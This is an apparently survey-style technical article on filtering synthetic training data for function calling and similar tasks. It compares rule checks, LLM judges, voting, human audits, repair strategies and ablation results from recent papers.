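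The same method works for function calls. A second model gets the question and the tool definition and writes its own call, and a program compares the two calls. The call for "tomorrow" would not match, nor would the call with the invented city if the second model asked the user for a city instead of guessing. This check is weaker than the one for spreadsheets, where the real formula supplies a correct output to compare with. Here the program only compares one model's answer with another's, so a wrong call gets through if both models misread the question in the same way.

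### One judge or a vote

Suppose three judges each miss 30% of faulty examples, and an example needs the approval of all three. If their mistakes are independent, only 2.7% of the faulty examples get through. If they all miss the same ones, 30% still get through.

In practice the mistakes overlap heavily. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, ran the same judge several times on each item and measured how correlated its errors were, where 1 means the runs always err together. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues (2025), in a study of more than 350 models cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), found that the larger and more accurate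 models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

The voting rule also affects how many errors the judges catch. In the study of programming feedback, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. When Jain and colleagues instead rejected any comment that at least four judges objected to, they caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. They used human labels to help choose the threshold of four, so this method needs some labelled data.

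Requiring more judges to agree quickly reduces the amount of data. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) required unanimous approval of examples generated for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With one judge, 16,147 examples remained, with two 9,312, and with three 6,438. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.1%, a small gain for losing 60% of the examples.

A vote of the three best judges in OSReward was only about a point more accurate than the best judge alone. When Sun and colleagues built their own training set, they kept only the runs on which strong judges almost all agreed, about 85% of the total. This is a sensible use of several judges, because a training set doesn't need a verdict on every example, but the filtering still leaves in errors that all the judges share.

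### Testing a judge against human labels

To test a judge, the builder has people label a random sample of examples without seeing the judge's verdicts. The builder then counts false acceptances and false rejections separately, because a single summary figure can hide one of the two.

*SynAE* (2026), a framework for measuring the quality of synthetic tool-use data, had a small model, Mistral 7B, judge 100 synthetic samples and compared its verdicts with human labels. The F1 score was 0.86. That sounds good, but if three quarters of the samples are valid, a judge that accepts everything also gets 0.86. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

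κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the observed share of matching labels and e is the share expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. A judge that accepts everything has a kappa of zero. The judge in SynAE had a kappa of 0.61, so it did detect faults, though less reliably than the F1 score suggests.

For DKL, experts labelled 100 question-and-answer pairs and called 24 of them ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or dependent on missing context. The filter removed about 71% of these, or 17 of the 24. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 85%. Bhushan and colleagues don't report false rejections, but a rough estimate is possible. The filter discarded 26% of the pairs from one manual and 32% from the other, or about 29 in 100. If 17 of those were ill-formed, the other 12 came from the 76 sound pairs, a false rejection rate of about 16%. (The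 filter cleaned test questions, not training data, and the experts' "ill-formed" label did not cover factual errors.)

How the builder draws the sample also affects the result. *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for document search, tested a filter on 240 items, half accepted by the filter and half rejected.

| | Faulty according to people | Sound according to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter rejected | 69 | 51 |
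| Filter accepted | 8 | 112 |

The filter caught 69 of the 77 faulty items, or 90%, but this figure holds for the whole pool only if the filter rejects half of it. If it rejected 20% of a pool of 1,000 items, it would catch 115 faulty ones and miss 53, a catch rate of 68%. The shares within each row don't depend on the rejection rate in this way. Among the accepted items, 7% were faulty, and among the rejected items, 43% were sound.

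Human labels also contain errors. The experts agreed only moderately on one of the two kinds of answer in DKL, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.66. Judges are not fully consistent either. Sun and colleagues found that rerunning a judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6–9% of the verdicts.

### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

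Human labels are expensive, so some builders compare their judge with another model instead. *From Procedures to Permissions* compared its judge, GLM-5.2, with GPT-6 Sol on 100 runs, and the two agreed on 91. GLM-5.2 accepted about 65% of runs overall. If both models accepted that share of these 100 runs, they would agree on about 55 by chance, so kappa would be about 0.8.

This agreement is strong, but it only sets an upper limit on the judges' accuracy. One judge was wrong on each of the nine runs where they disagreed, so their average accuracy is at most 95.5%. It could be much lower, because both may be wrong about any of the other 91 runs. If 30 of the 100 runs were faulty and both judges accepted the same 15, they could still agree on 91 runs, but each would have a false acceptance rate of at least 50%.

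The comparison in *From Procedures to Permissions* measures whether the choice of judge matters, as the paper says. The paper also takes the result as support for using the judge as a filter. Showing that the judge works as a filter would require human labels, particularly since GLM-5.2 also generates the pipeline's data. In OSReward, the top judges agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.71 and still made mistakes on the same difficult runs.

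### Leniency

Many judges accept too much. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be right 91% of the time, less often than a judge that accepted everything (92.5%). Filtering with the first judge would reduce the share of invalid feedback only from 7.5% to 6.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback.

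In OSReward, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task.

Other studies find the opposite or mixed results. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), a model that filtered test items kept a similar or smaller share than human annotators, and each annotator accepted at least 88% of what it kept. A GPT-5 filter in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026) also tended to be too strict, though this is based on only 30 samples. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, compared four judges with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Adding labelled examples to the prompt cut Fanar's ratio of missed violations to false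 alarms from as high as 20:1 to about 5:1.

Leniency is therefore common, but it depends on the model, the prompt and the task. A judge that was strict in someone else's pipeline may not be strict in a new one.

### Preference for the judge's own family

A model that ranks its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates these explanations by comparing the rank a model gives its own medical answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.

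The evidence that judges favour other models from the same family is weaker. The medical study found an effect of about the same size for whole families, but its calculation included each judge's judgements of its own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges of text about images, found a preference in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen models. If each pairing had an even chance of showing a preference, at least 9 would do so about 7% of the time. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues (2026) that found same-family preference even when the judges followed a detailed rubric.

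These studies mostly concern ranking and grading answers, so the effect on a filter that accepts or rejects training examples may differ. Still, it seems prudent not to use the generator as the judge, as both the formula study and *From Procedures to Permissions* did. A judge from another model family is even better if it is equally accurate.

### Length and style

Yang and colleagues added harmless, generic padding to answers and measured how much it influenced the judges. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.547 on their measure of bias towards longer answers, and the MiniMax models scored about 0.13. The smallest Qwen3 model also changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, compared with 12–15% for MiniMax. Length can still affect a filter that looks at one example at a time, although order matters little in that case.

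*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which invented references and rich formatting also swayed judges. A judge with such a bias would favour long, heavily formatted answers when selecting fine-tuning data, and the trained model would learn to write them. A builder can test for this bias by adding padding or formatting to a few hundred rejected examples and counting how many the judge now accepts.

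### Content the judge cannot verify

Judges do worst on the examples where a second opinion would be most useful. OSReward has a subset of 284 difficult runs, mostly ones the human annotators had at first disagreed on. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 89.7% accuracy on the full set to 69.7% on this subset, and the average judge fell to 52%. About 70% of the difficult runs were failures, so rejecting every run would have matched the best judge's accuracy. Some of the weaker judges accepted nearly all the failures. Newer models may well do better, but longer reasoning barely improved the strongest judges tested.

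Judges may also overlook a faulty step when the final answer is right. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists this as a known bias called fallacy oversight. It matters for fine-tuning because the model learns from every step of a worked solution, including any faulty ones.

In other cases the judge lacks the information it needs to check the answer. If the weather service returns 18 degrees and the answer to the user gives 18 degrees, a judge can confirm that the two match. It can't detect whether the service ignored the requested city and returned the weather for somewhere else.

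## Combining the checks and measuring the noise that remains

Most pipelines use both rules and a judge, and an example normally has to pass every check. The order of the checks therefore has little effect on which examples are kept, but it can considerably change the number of model calls, because a judge needs one for every example it reads.

### Why the rules usually run first

In the APIGen data of Liu and colleagues, the format and execution checks removed 19,807 of the 40,000 examples from DeepSeek-Coder, so only about half went to the semantic judge. With DeepSeek-V2, a better generator, the same checks removed 4,176 examples and reduced judge calls by only about a tenth.

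Running the cheapest check first is a good habit but not quite the best rule. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove that the expected cost is lowest when the checks run in increasing order of

c / (1 − p)

where c is the cost of a check per example and p is the share of examples that pass it. The proof compares two neighbouring checks. Running A and then B costs c_A + p_A·c_B per example, and the reverse order costs c_B + p_B·c_A. The first is cheaper exactly when A has the lower ratio, so swapping any pair that is out of order reduces the cost.

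Suppose one judge costs 10 units per example and rejects 5%, and another costs 15 and rejects 50%. Running the cheaper judge first costs an average of 10 + 0.95 × 15 = 24.25 units per example, while running the other first costs 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 20. A parser should almost always run before a judge. If the judge costs 500 times as much, the parser should go first as long as it rejects more than one example in 500. The proof assumes that the checks reject examples independently of one another, which isn't quite true of real checks.

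Two technical reports from 2025 show what this looks like in practice. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), published in March, describes the Ling models of the Chinese company Ant Group. The Ling team generated several candidate responses to each prompt and filtered them by subject:

- **Code.** Rules and execution tests came first. A language model then wrote further test cases, and only solutions that passed every stage stayed in.
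- **Mathematics.** A language model translated the calculation into Python, and running the program checked both the final answer and the intermediate steps.
- **Logic.** A majority vote picked the best solution.

An LLM judge with a detailed checklist then assessed the remaining responses, along with creative writing and general questions, which had not gone through these filters. The Ling team calls the filters for all three subjects rule-based, although a model writes the tests and the Python code. The team reports that the filters removed many incorrect responses and few correct ones, but gives no counts.

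*State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), from December, describes Mify-Coder, a 2.5-billion-parameter coding model from the Indian company Infosys. Its synthetic data went through five stages:

1. A program grouped examples by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and removed near-duplicates.
2. Schema checks enforced the required format.
3. A filter removed examples that overlapped with test sets.
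4. Three language models scored relevance, correctness, coherence and safety.
5. For dialogues, a further check confirmed that each speaker kept to its role.

Removing duplicates this early saves work later, but here the order does affect the result. If the filter keeps one of the forty Palo Alto questions and that one has the wrong call, a later check will remove it, leaving the set with no Palo Alto question even if the other 39 were sound. Removing duplicates last avoids this. Order also matters for a judge that reads execution results, as in APIGen, because it has to run after the execution.

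A newer pipeline, described in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026), adds a third, more expensive layer. It generated tasks that require several calls to Korean government services. Rules removed malformed examples, near-duplicates, answers that were error messages, and questions about live data, whose answers would keep changing. A judge then removed tasks whose answers no program could grade, tasks that gave away an answer, and tasks with calls that made no difference to the result. For instance, one question asked for the municipality of sports facilities in Gimpo City and then for the number of golf courses there. The first call is unnecessary because the question already names the city.

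Kim and colleagues removed tasks of the last two kinds only when two judges agreed. This protects sound examples but lets more faults through. If each judge catches 70% of the faults and wrongly rejects 10% of sound examples, and their errors are independent, requiring both to reject an example catches 49% of the faults and wrongly rejects 1% of sound examples. Because neither the rules nor the judge could detect a wrong stored answer, the pipeline solved every task again from scratch.

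### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A generator writes 10,000 candidate examples, of which 1,200 have a structural fault, such as a missing parameter, and 800 have a semantic fault, such as the wrong day. The other 8,000 are sound. The rules catch 95% of the structural faults and none of the semantic ones, and they wrongly reject 1% of sound examples. The judge catches 50% of the structural faults and 70% of the semantic ones, and it wrongly rejects 10% of sound examples. The table assumes that the rules and the judge make errors independently.

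| Checks | Structural faults left | Semantic faults left | Sound examples left | Residual noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,200 | 800 | 8,000 | 20.0% |
| Rules alone | 60 | 800 | 7,920 | 9.8% |
| Judge alone | 600 | 240 | 7,200 | 10.4% |
| Both | 30 | 240 | 7,128 | 3.6% |

Either layer alone roughly halves the noise, and the two together cut it by more than four fifths. Together they also discard 10.9% of the sound examples (872), nearly all because of the judge.

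The rules do slightly better than the judge here only because of the particular mix of faults. With 400 structural and 1,600 semantic faults, the same rules would leave 17.0% noise, the judge 8.6% and both together 6.4%. A builder using a newer generator may see a mix closer to this second one.

In general, let f_k be the share of candidates with fault k, and m_k the share of those that pass every check. Let g be the share of candidates that are sound, and s the share of sound candidates that pass every check. The residual noise is then

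R = Σ f_k·m_k / (Σ f_k·m_k + g·s)

If the layers err independently, m_k is the product of their false acceptance rates for that fault, and s is the product of the shares of sound examples that each layer accepts. For the two layers in the table:

R = (0.12 × 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 1 × 0.3) / (0.027 + 0.8 × 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.027 / 0.7398 = 3.6%

The formula also shows that improving the judge would reduce the residual noise more than improving the rules. Perfect rules would lower it only from 3.6% to 3.3%, because 240 of the 270 remaining faults are semantic. A judge that caught 80% of semantic faults instead of 70% would lower it to 2.6%.

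### When both layers miss the same examples

Independence is the weak point of this calculation. The structural faults that get past the rules may be the subtle ones, and a judge may overlook those more often than it overlooks a missing brace. For two checks with false acceptance rates a₁ and a₂, the share of faults that pass both is

m = a₁·a₂ + ρ·√(a₁(1 − a₁)·a₂(1 − a₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses on that kind of fault.

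In the worst case for this example, the judge misses all 60 structural faults that the rules missed. The filtered set then contains 300 faulty examples instead of 270, and the residual noise is 4.0% instead of 3.6%. The change is small because the rules let few structural faults through. The number of remaining semantic faults stays the same, since the rules caught none of them.

Shared misses matter much more when both layers check for the same thing. Suppose the builder adds a second judge with the same error rates as the first. The table shows the result for different correlations between the two judges' errors, on both faulty and sound examples.

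| Correlation | Faulty examples left | Residual noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 87 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 133 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 179 | 2.6% |
| 0.75 | 224 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 270 | 3.6% |

For different models, the measured averages fall in the upper half of this table. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 for nine judges, with individual pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. A standard formula converts such an average into an equivalent number of independent judges:

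n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

where k is the actual number of judges. This gives about 3.5 for the ten judges and 2.2 for the nine. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, 51 in all, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

An average can still be too optimistic for a filter, because the second judge has to catch the faults that the first one accepted. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* comes close to measuring how well it does this. The paper tested Jev and Decider, two classifiers that return probabilities instead of text, as a cheap first stage before an LLM judge. On Jev's most confident errors, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

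Sending only the uncertain cases to an LLM judge therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the thresholds chosen in hindsight. It can still save a lot of money, because the LLM judges cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the classifiers.

Repeated medical tests have the same problem. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stool test for bowel cancer that catches 90% of cases. If a repeat test were independent, the two together would catch 99.0%, but with a correlation of 0.75 they would catch 92.2%. In the real data, the first test caught nine of ten cancers, and the second missed the same one. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is in the expected direction.

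A second semantic layer should therefore have some evidence that the first lacked, such as the execution result or the source document.

### Auditing both piles

In a real dataset nobody knows how many faults there are, so the builder has to estimate the residual noise by hand-labelling two random samples, one from the accepted examples and one from the rejected ones. As in a test of a judge, the person labelling doesn't see the verdicts. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used a blind audit of this kind on an automated pipeline that classified research papers and the variables in them. The audit of 1,000 papers led to a deliberately conservative correction that cut one of the pipeline's main counts to 42% of its original value.

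The worked example has 7,398 accepted and 2,602 rejected candidates. Suppose the builder labels 300 of the accepted ones and finds 11 faulty, and labels 100 of the rejected ones and finds 34 sound. The estimated residual noise is 11/300, or 3.7%. A suitable 95% confidence interval for a small share like this is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96. It runs from 2.1% to 6.4%. To halve the width, the builder would have to label about four times as many examples.

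About 34% of the candidates in the rejected sample were sound, with an interval from 25% to 44%. Scaling both samples up to the full accepted and rejected sets gives about 7,127 sound examples accepted and 885 rejected, so the filter rejects about 11% of sound examples (its false rejection rate).

Many audits cover only accepted examples. For APIGen, three people inspected 600 examples from the released dataset and found issues in 28, so Liu and colleagues report that about 95.3% of the data is of very high quality. If the 600 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining noise is 3.2% to 6.7%, or about 1,900 to 4,000 of the 60,000 released examples. Liu and colleagues call the issues minor, but they include inaccurate parameter values, which teach the model to make wrong calls. They also credit the format and execution checks for the high quality, but the inspection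 can't support that because every example in the sample had also passed the semantic check. They don't report inspecting any rejected examples, so the share of sound examples that APIGen discards is unknown.

The opposite mistake is to label only the examples that a check has flagged, which leaves the bad examples it missed uncounted. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination. Estimates of the test's accuracy are then biased unless the analysis corrects for the missing examinations.

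A small audit can find no faults even when the data contains some. If the true noise rate is r, the chance of drawing n sound examples in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for r of about 3/n. The noise rate could therefore still be about 3% after 100 sound examples, or about 1% after 300.

Samples of 100 are nevertheless common. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) had people check 100 of 28,683 synthetic examples, and they agreed with the pipeline on 92. If those 100 were a simple random sample, the disagreement rate in the full set could be anywhere from 4% to 15%.

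If the accepted examples fall into groups, such as different tools or different ranges of judge score, the builder can sample each group separately and weight the results by group size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated such audits on multiple-choice answers from GPT-5.5, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when the labels were divided equally among the groups, and 2.46 points when they were divided in proportion to group size. Equal division did worse because it put too many labels in groups that contained few answers. The method works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, since they only define the groups.

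It is tempting to have another judge do the audit and correct for its errors. If the judge accepts a share q of the examples, and is known to accept a share s of sound ones and a share a of faulty ones, then the true share of sound examples is

(q − a) / (s − a)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating such error rates from human-labeled examples, because the judge's raw pass rate is generally biased. But measuring s and a also takes human labels, and Choi and colleagues found that correcting the judge seldom reduces the number needed. The corrected judge needed fewer labels than a plain random audit in only 6 of 56 judge-model pairings, and in none on a second benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking the answers directly.

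The judge in the worked example accepts 30% of semantic faults in the raw pool. If the builder runs it again on the filtered set, it will accept nearly all of the semantic faults there, because it accepted them the first time. A different judge with correlated errors will have the same problem to a lesser degree. The labels for the correction therefore have to come from the filtered set, so the builder might as well use them to estimate the remaining noise directly.

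### Discarding, regenerating or repairing

The simplest way to deal with a rejected example is to discard it and generate more candidates to replace it. At a pass rate of 58%, a set of 2,000 examples needs about 3,450 candidates. The builder can also regenerate the example by asking the generator for a new response to the same prompt, or repair it using the reason for the rejection, for example by telling the generator that `get_forecast` isn't on the list of tools. The builder can repair the call for "tomorrow" either by changing the call or by changing the user's question to ask about tomorrow. Any new or repaired example should go through all the checks again.

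Each time a response is regenerated, the judge has another chance to accept a faulty one. Suppose the available tools can't answer the question, so every response that makes a call is faulty, and the judge accepts 30% of such responses. With five retries after the first attempt, and independent errors, the chance that the judge accepts a faulty response rises to 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. Prompts that needed several attempts are therefore worth auditing separately.

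*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) shows that many generated tasks can still be faulty after retries get them to run. Of 1,200 generated tasks, 1,119 passed an execution check within five attempts, and 1,106 of those got a working evaluation environment within three. A final check of the evaluation results removed 194 of the 1,106 as unusable, more than a sixth, leaving 912.

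Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of the three options in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*. They used three Qwen3 models of different sizes to write questions and answers about 1,500 passages from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia, and planted faults in about a fifth of the examples. Each example included a record of its source passage, or provenance, and had to pass two judges. One checked the answer's claims against the passage, and the other scored general quality without seeing the passage.

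The study compared three ways of handling a rejection:

- **Hard filtering** discarded the example.
- **Naive retry** generated a fresh response from the original prompt, up to five times.
- **Adaptive repair** depended on which judge had objected. After an unsupported claim, the generator tried again with a different temperature (the setting for randomness), with a stricter instruction to use only the passage, or with a new question. After a low quality score, a model rewrote the answer once, using the judge's criticism.

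For unsupported claims, then, "repair" amounts to regeneration with better-chosen settings. The table shows the share of examples each method kept, with a 14-billion-parameter model as the judge.

| Generator size | Hard filtering | Naive retry | Adaptive repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7 billion | 57.9% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| 4 billion | 57.8% | 73.6% | 85.8% |
| 8 billion | 57.8% | 72.2% | 88.5% |

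Across all three generators, hard filtering kept 14,047 examples and adaptive repair kept 19,940, or 42% more. Assuming naive retry started from the same pools, it kept about 17,350, so retrying alone achieved more than half of the gain. The advantage of repair was small for the weakest generator and large for the other two, perhaps because stronger models make better use of specific instructions.

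It is less clear whether the recovered examples are good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that, with the largest generator, repair caught 89.3% of the planted faults and retry only 48.7%. The two figures seem to measure different things. Rejecting 89.3% of the planted faults would remove about 18% of the pool, but repair rejected only 11.5% in the end. The 89.3% therefore looks like the result of the first pass through the judges, before any repair, while the 48.7% is consistent with the final result of retry. Neither figure gives the noise rate among the recovered examples, which would take a separate audit. There is some reason to do one, because the rewriting step gives the generator the judge's feedback and then uses the same judge to check the rewrite.

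The planted faults also show that both judges often missed flawed instructions. With the largest generator and before any recovery, they rejected 89% of the answers that contradicted the passage but only 42% of the examples with a flawed instruction. With a larger judge, the rejection rate for flawed instructions fell to 28%.

Repair is worth less when a retry nearly always works. *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (2026) compared repair with plain resampling on simulated scenes for training robots. Resampling saved 96.5% of the scenes, and repair based on a diagnosis of the failure saved 97.2%. Repair also raised the time per saved scene from 21.6 to 23.3 seconds and the number of model calls from 0.12 to 0.31.

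Kim and colleagues' pipeline for Korean government services repairs the stored answer instead of the whole example. When an independent solution to the task is judged correct, the pipeline replaces the original answer with it. This keeps good questions in the set even if their original answers were wrong. However, a new solution that is wrongly judged correct can replace an answer that was right.

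## What each layer adds to the trained model, and what a judge alone misses

A lower noise rate matters only if it leads to a better model. Researchers test whether it does with ablations, in which they remove one part of a pipeline, train a model on the resulting data and measure how its score changes.

### Rules and a judge improve different things

For ToolACE, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of their data and tested the models on BFCL, the function-calling leaderboard. The syntax-tree score below is based on comparing each call with a correct one, and the executable score is based on running the call. The irrelevance score is the percentage of the time that the model correctly made no call when no tool suited the question.

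| Training data | Syntax tree | Executable | Irrelevance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unverified | 90.82 | 91.18 | 82.92 | 89.59 |
| Passed the rules | 90.56 | 92.79 | 90.00 | 90.47 |
| Passed the rules and the judge | 91.90 | 91.81 | 89.17 | 91.41 |

The rules raised the overall score by 0.9 points, and adding the judge raised it by another 0.9. The percentages are consistent with a test of 1,700 questions, 240 of which had no suitable tool. If those counts are right, the rules led to 17 more correct answers on the 240 questions with no suitable tool and 2 fewer on the other 1,460. Adding the judge then led to 2 fewer correct answers on the 240 and 18 more on the 1,460.

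The rules mostly helped the model learn when not to call a tool. One likely reason is that they remove examples in which the assistant calls a function that isn't on the list. A model trained on such examples may learn to call a function even when none fits. The judge mostly improved the calls themselves, but only on the syntax-tree measure. Executable accuracy fell by a point when Liu and colleagues added the judge, which doesn't fit well with their description of it as indispensable.

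Some of these differences could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues trained their GENESISFUNC model three times with different random seeds, and its scores on a similar part of BFCL had a standard deviation of 0.42. If ToolACE's scores vary as much, two runs on identical data would typically differ by about 0.6 points. The combined gain of 1.8 points is well above that, but the gain from either layer alone is not far above it.

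In APIGen, Liu and colleagues put rejected examples back into the training set, including some that had failed the execution check and some that had failed the semantic check. Models with 1.3 billion and about 7 billion parameters both did worse on BFCL as a result, the smaller one more so. The paper shows the drops in a chart but doesn't give their size in the text.

If the rejected examples came from the two generators behind the released dataset, about 8,400 had failed execution and 9,000 had failed the semantic check, compared with 60,000 accepted. The models trained with rejected examples included had more data but did worse, so those examples seem to have been harmful and not just useless.

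### What these two ablations leave open

Each layer removes examples, so the three ToolACE datasets differ in size, but the paper doesn't report by how much. The smallest set gave the best overall score, so more data can't explain the gain. But the mix of examples may also have changed. For instance, a filter that rejects many difficult examples leaves an easier set.

Another ToolACE experiment shows that the difficulty of the training examples can matter about as much as a layer of checking. Liu and colleagues ranked their data by the model's loss on each example, then trained on 60,000 easy, medium or hard ones. The overall scores were 90.47 for easy, 90.71 for medium and 89.65 for hard. The 1.1-point gap between medium and hard is slightly larger than the gain from either layer of checking.

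Neither paper trained a model on data that only a judge had checked. In ToolACE, the judge came after the rules, and in APIGen it checked only calls that had already run. The 0.9-point gain from ToolACE's rules is therefore relative to no checking. If a judge would have caught most of the same faults, adding rules to a judge would add less than 0.9 points.

A better experiment would compare four conditions (no checks, rules only, a judge only, and both), with training sets of equal size and several runs per condition.

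### One check at a time, with equal amounts of data

Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *SyntheT2C*, came closer to this design. They worked on translating medical questions into Cypher, a language for querying graph databases, which store entities and the relationships between them. GPT-4o wrote half of the synthetic queries, and the other half came from templates filled with values from the database. Five validators checked the queries:

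- The grammatical validator ran the query and required that it produce no error.
- The semantic validator asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether the query matched the question. It should reject a query about the neurology department, for example, if the question was about psychiatry.
- The entity validator required every name in the question to appear in the query.
- The schema validator required every relationship in the query to exist in the database.
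- The coherence validator ran the query and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether the results were the right kind of thing, such as foods when the question asked for foods.

Zhong and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on sets of 3,000 examples, using one validator per set, and tested it on 300 questions. "Quality" below is GPT-4o's assessment of the model's queries against human-written ones. "Result accuracy" is the share of returned results that are correct, so a query that returns one of ten correct results and nothing else scores 100%.

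| Training data | Quality | Result accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 38.67% | 27.83% |
| No validator | 38.34% | 27.96% |
| Grammatical | 38.34% | 28.95% |
| Semantic | 43.67% | 31.65% |
| Entity | 40.00% | 28.03% |
| Schema | 42.00% | 26.11% |
| Coherence | 41.33% | 32.05% |
| All five, plus a manual check | 44.00% | 39.65% |

Training on the fully checked data raised result accuracy by nearly 12 points, while training on unchecked data had almost no effect. The manual check probably contributed little, since people rejected fewer than 2% of the queries that reached them. The results are good evidence for combining checks, and the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

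The results for single validators are much weaker evidence. With 300 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so most of the differences between the validators could be chance. There is another reason to doubt the apparent gain in the semantic row, where a judge worked alone. Zhong and colleagues didn't run the two model-based validators on GPT-4o's half of the data, because they thought neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor GPT-4o could assess it accurately. The semantic validator rejected about 8% of the template queries. If the ablation worked the same way, the validator changed only about 4% of the training set, which seems too little to raise quality by five points.

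Between 96% and 100% of the queries ran without an error, so the execution check had almost nothing to remove. The grammatical row therefore doesn't show that execution checks are useless.

### Small training sets

GENESISFUNC, from May 2026, has a training set of 4,500 dialogues. Xu and colleagues removed the rule checker, the judge and the human review at once, so their ablation can't show how much each layer adds.

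| Model | BFCL, curated functions | BFCL, user-contributed functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 88.60 | 77.79 |
| Fine-tuned without the three checks | 92.68 | 83.08 |
| Fine-tuned with them | 93.31 | 83.78 |

Fine-tuning without these checks produced about seven eighths of the total improvement. The remaining 0.6 and 0.7 points are about two and three standard errors, respectively, if the model trained without the checks varied between runs as much as the full one.

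The small effect isn't surprising. The rules and the judge flagged only about 5% of the dialogues, or about 225, which people then reviewed and corrected where necessary. The "unchecked" data had also already been through a judge, because a model picks the best of four candidate dialogues in each round of generation. Removing that earlier judge in a separate test clearly reduced accuracy.

*MedSynth* (Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge on an even smaller set. Its pipeline writes medical notes and matching doctor-patient conversations. GPT-4o invents a scenario, then a second GPT-4o agent judges whether it is medically accurate, plausible and different enough from earlier scenarios for the same disease. The judge sends rejected scenarios back with suggestions.

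The researchers generated 246 examples with this judge and 246 without it, for the same diseases. They added 67 role-played examples from an existing dataset to each set and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each. A jury of three language models compared the outputs. The jury preferred the model trained on the data generated with the judge in 57.5% of cases when the task was to write a note from a conversation. When the task was to write a conversation from a note, it preferred the other model in 55% of cases.

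The test set appears to have had 40 cases, which makes the results 23 to 17 and 22 to 18. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 17 would occur about 43% of the time, so the experiment gives no real evidence that the judge helped or hurt. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.3 70B as the scenario judge also produced results close to even.

The jury's preferences are uncertain too. In a comparison of MedSynth with another dataset, the jury preferred the MedSynth model in 24 of 40 cases. When three medical professionals judged 40 cases from the same comparison, their majority votes split 20 to 20.

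### Training on data that only a judge has filtered

At least five experiments from 2025 and 2026, including MedSynth, compared models trained with and without a judge's filter, but did not include a rule layer in the comparison. Only one of the five compared the judge with an execution check, and none concerns function calling.

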